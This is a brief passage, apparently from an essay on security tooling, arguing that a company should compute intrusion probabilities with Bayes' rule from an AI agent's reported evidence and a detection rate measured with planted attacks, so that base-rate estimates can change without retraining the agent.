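It may be simpler to keep the base rate out of the agent's answer. The agent reports the evidence it found and which logs it could search. The company then estimates d for those logs from planted attacks and calculates the probability of an intrusion with Bayes' rule. This lets the company change its estimate of the base rate without retraining the agent. If it lowers the estimate from 5% to 2%, the probability after the same empty hunt falls from 1% to 0.4%.
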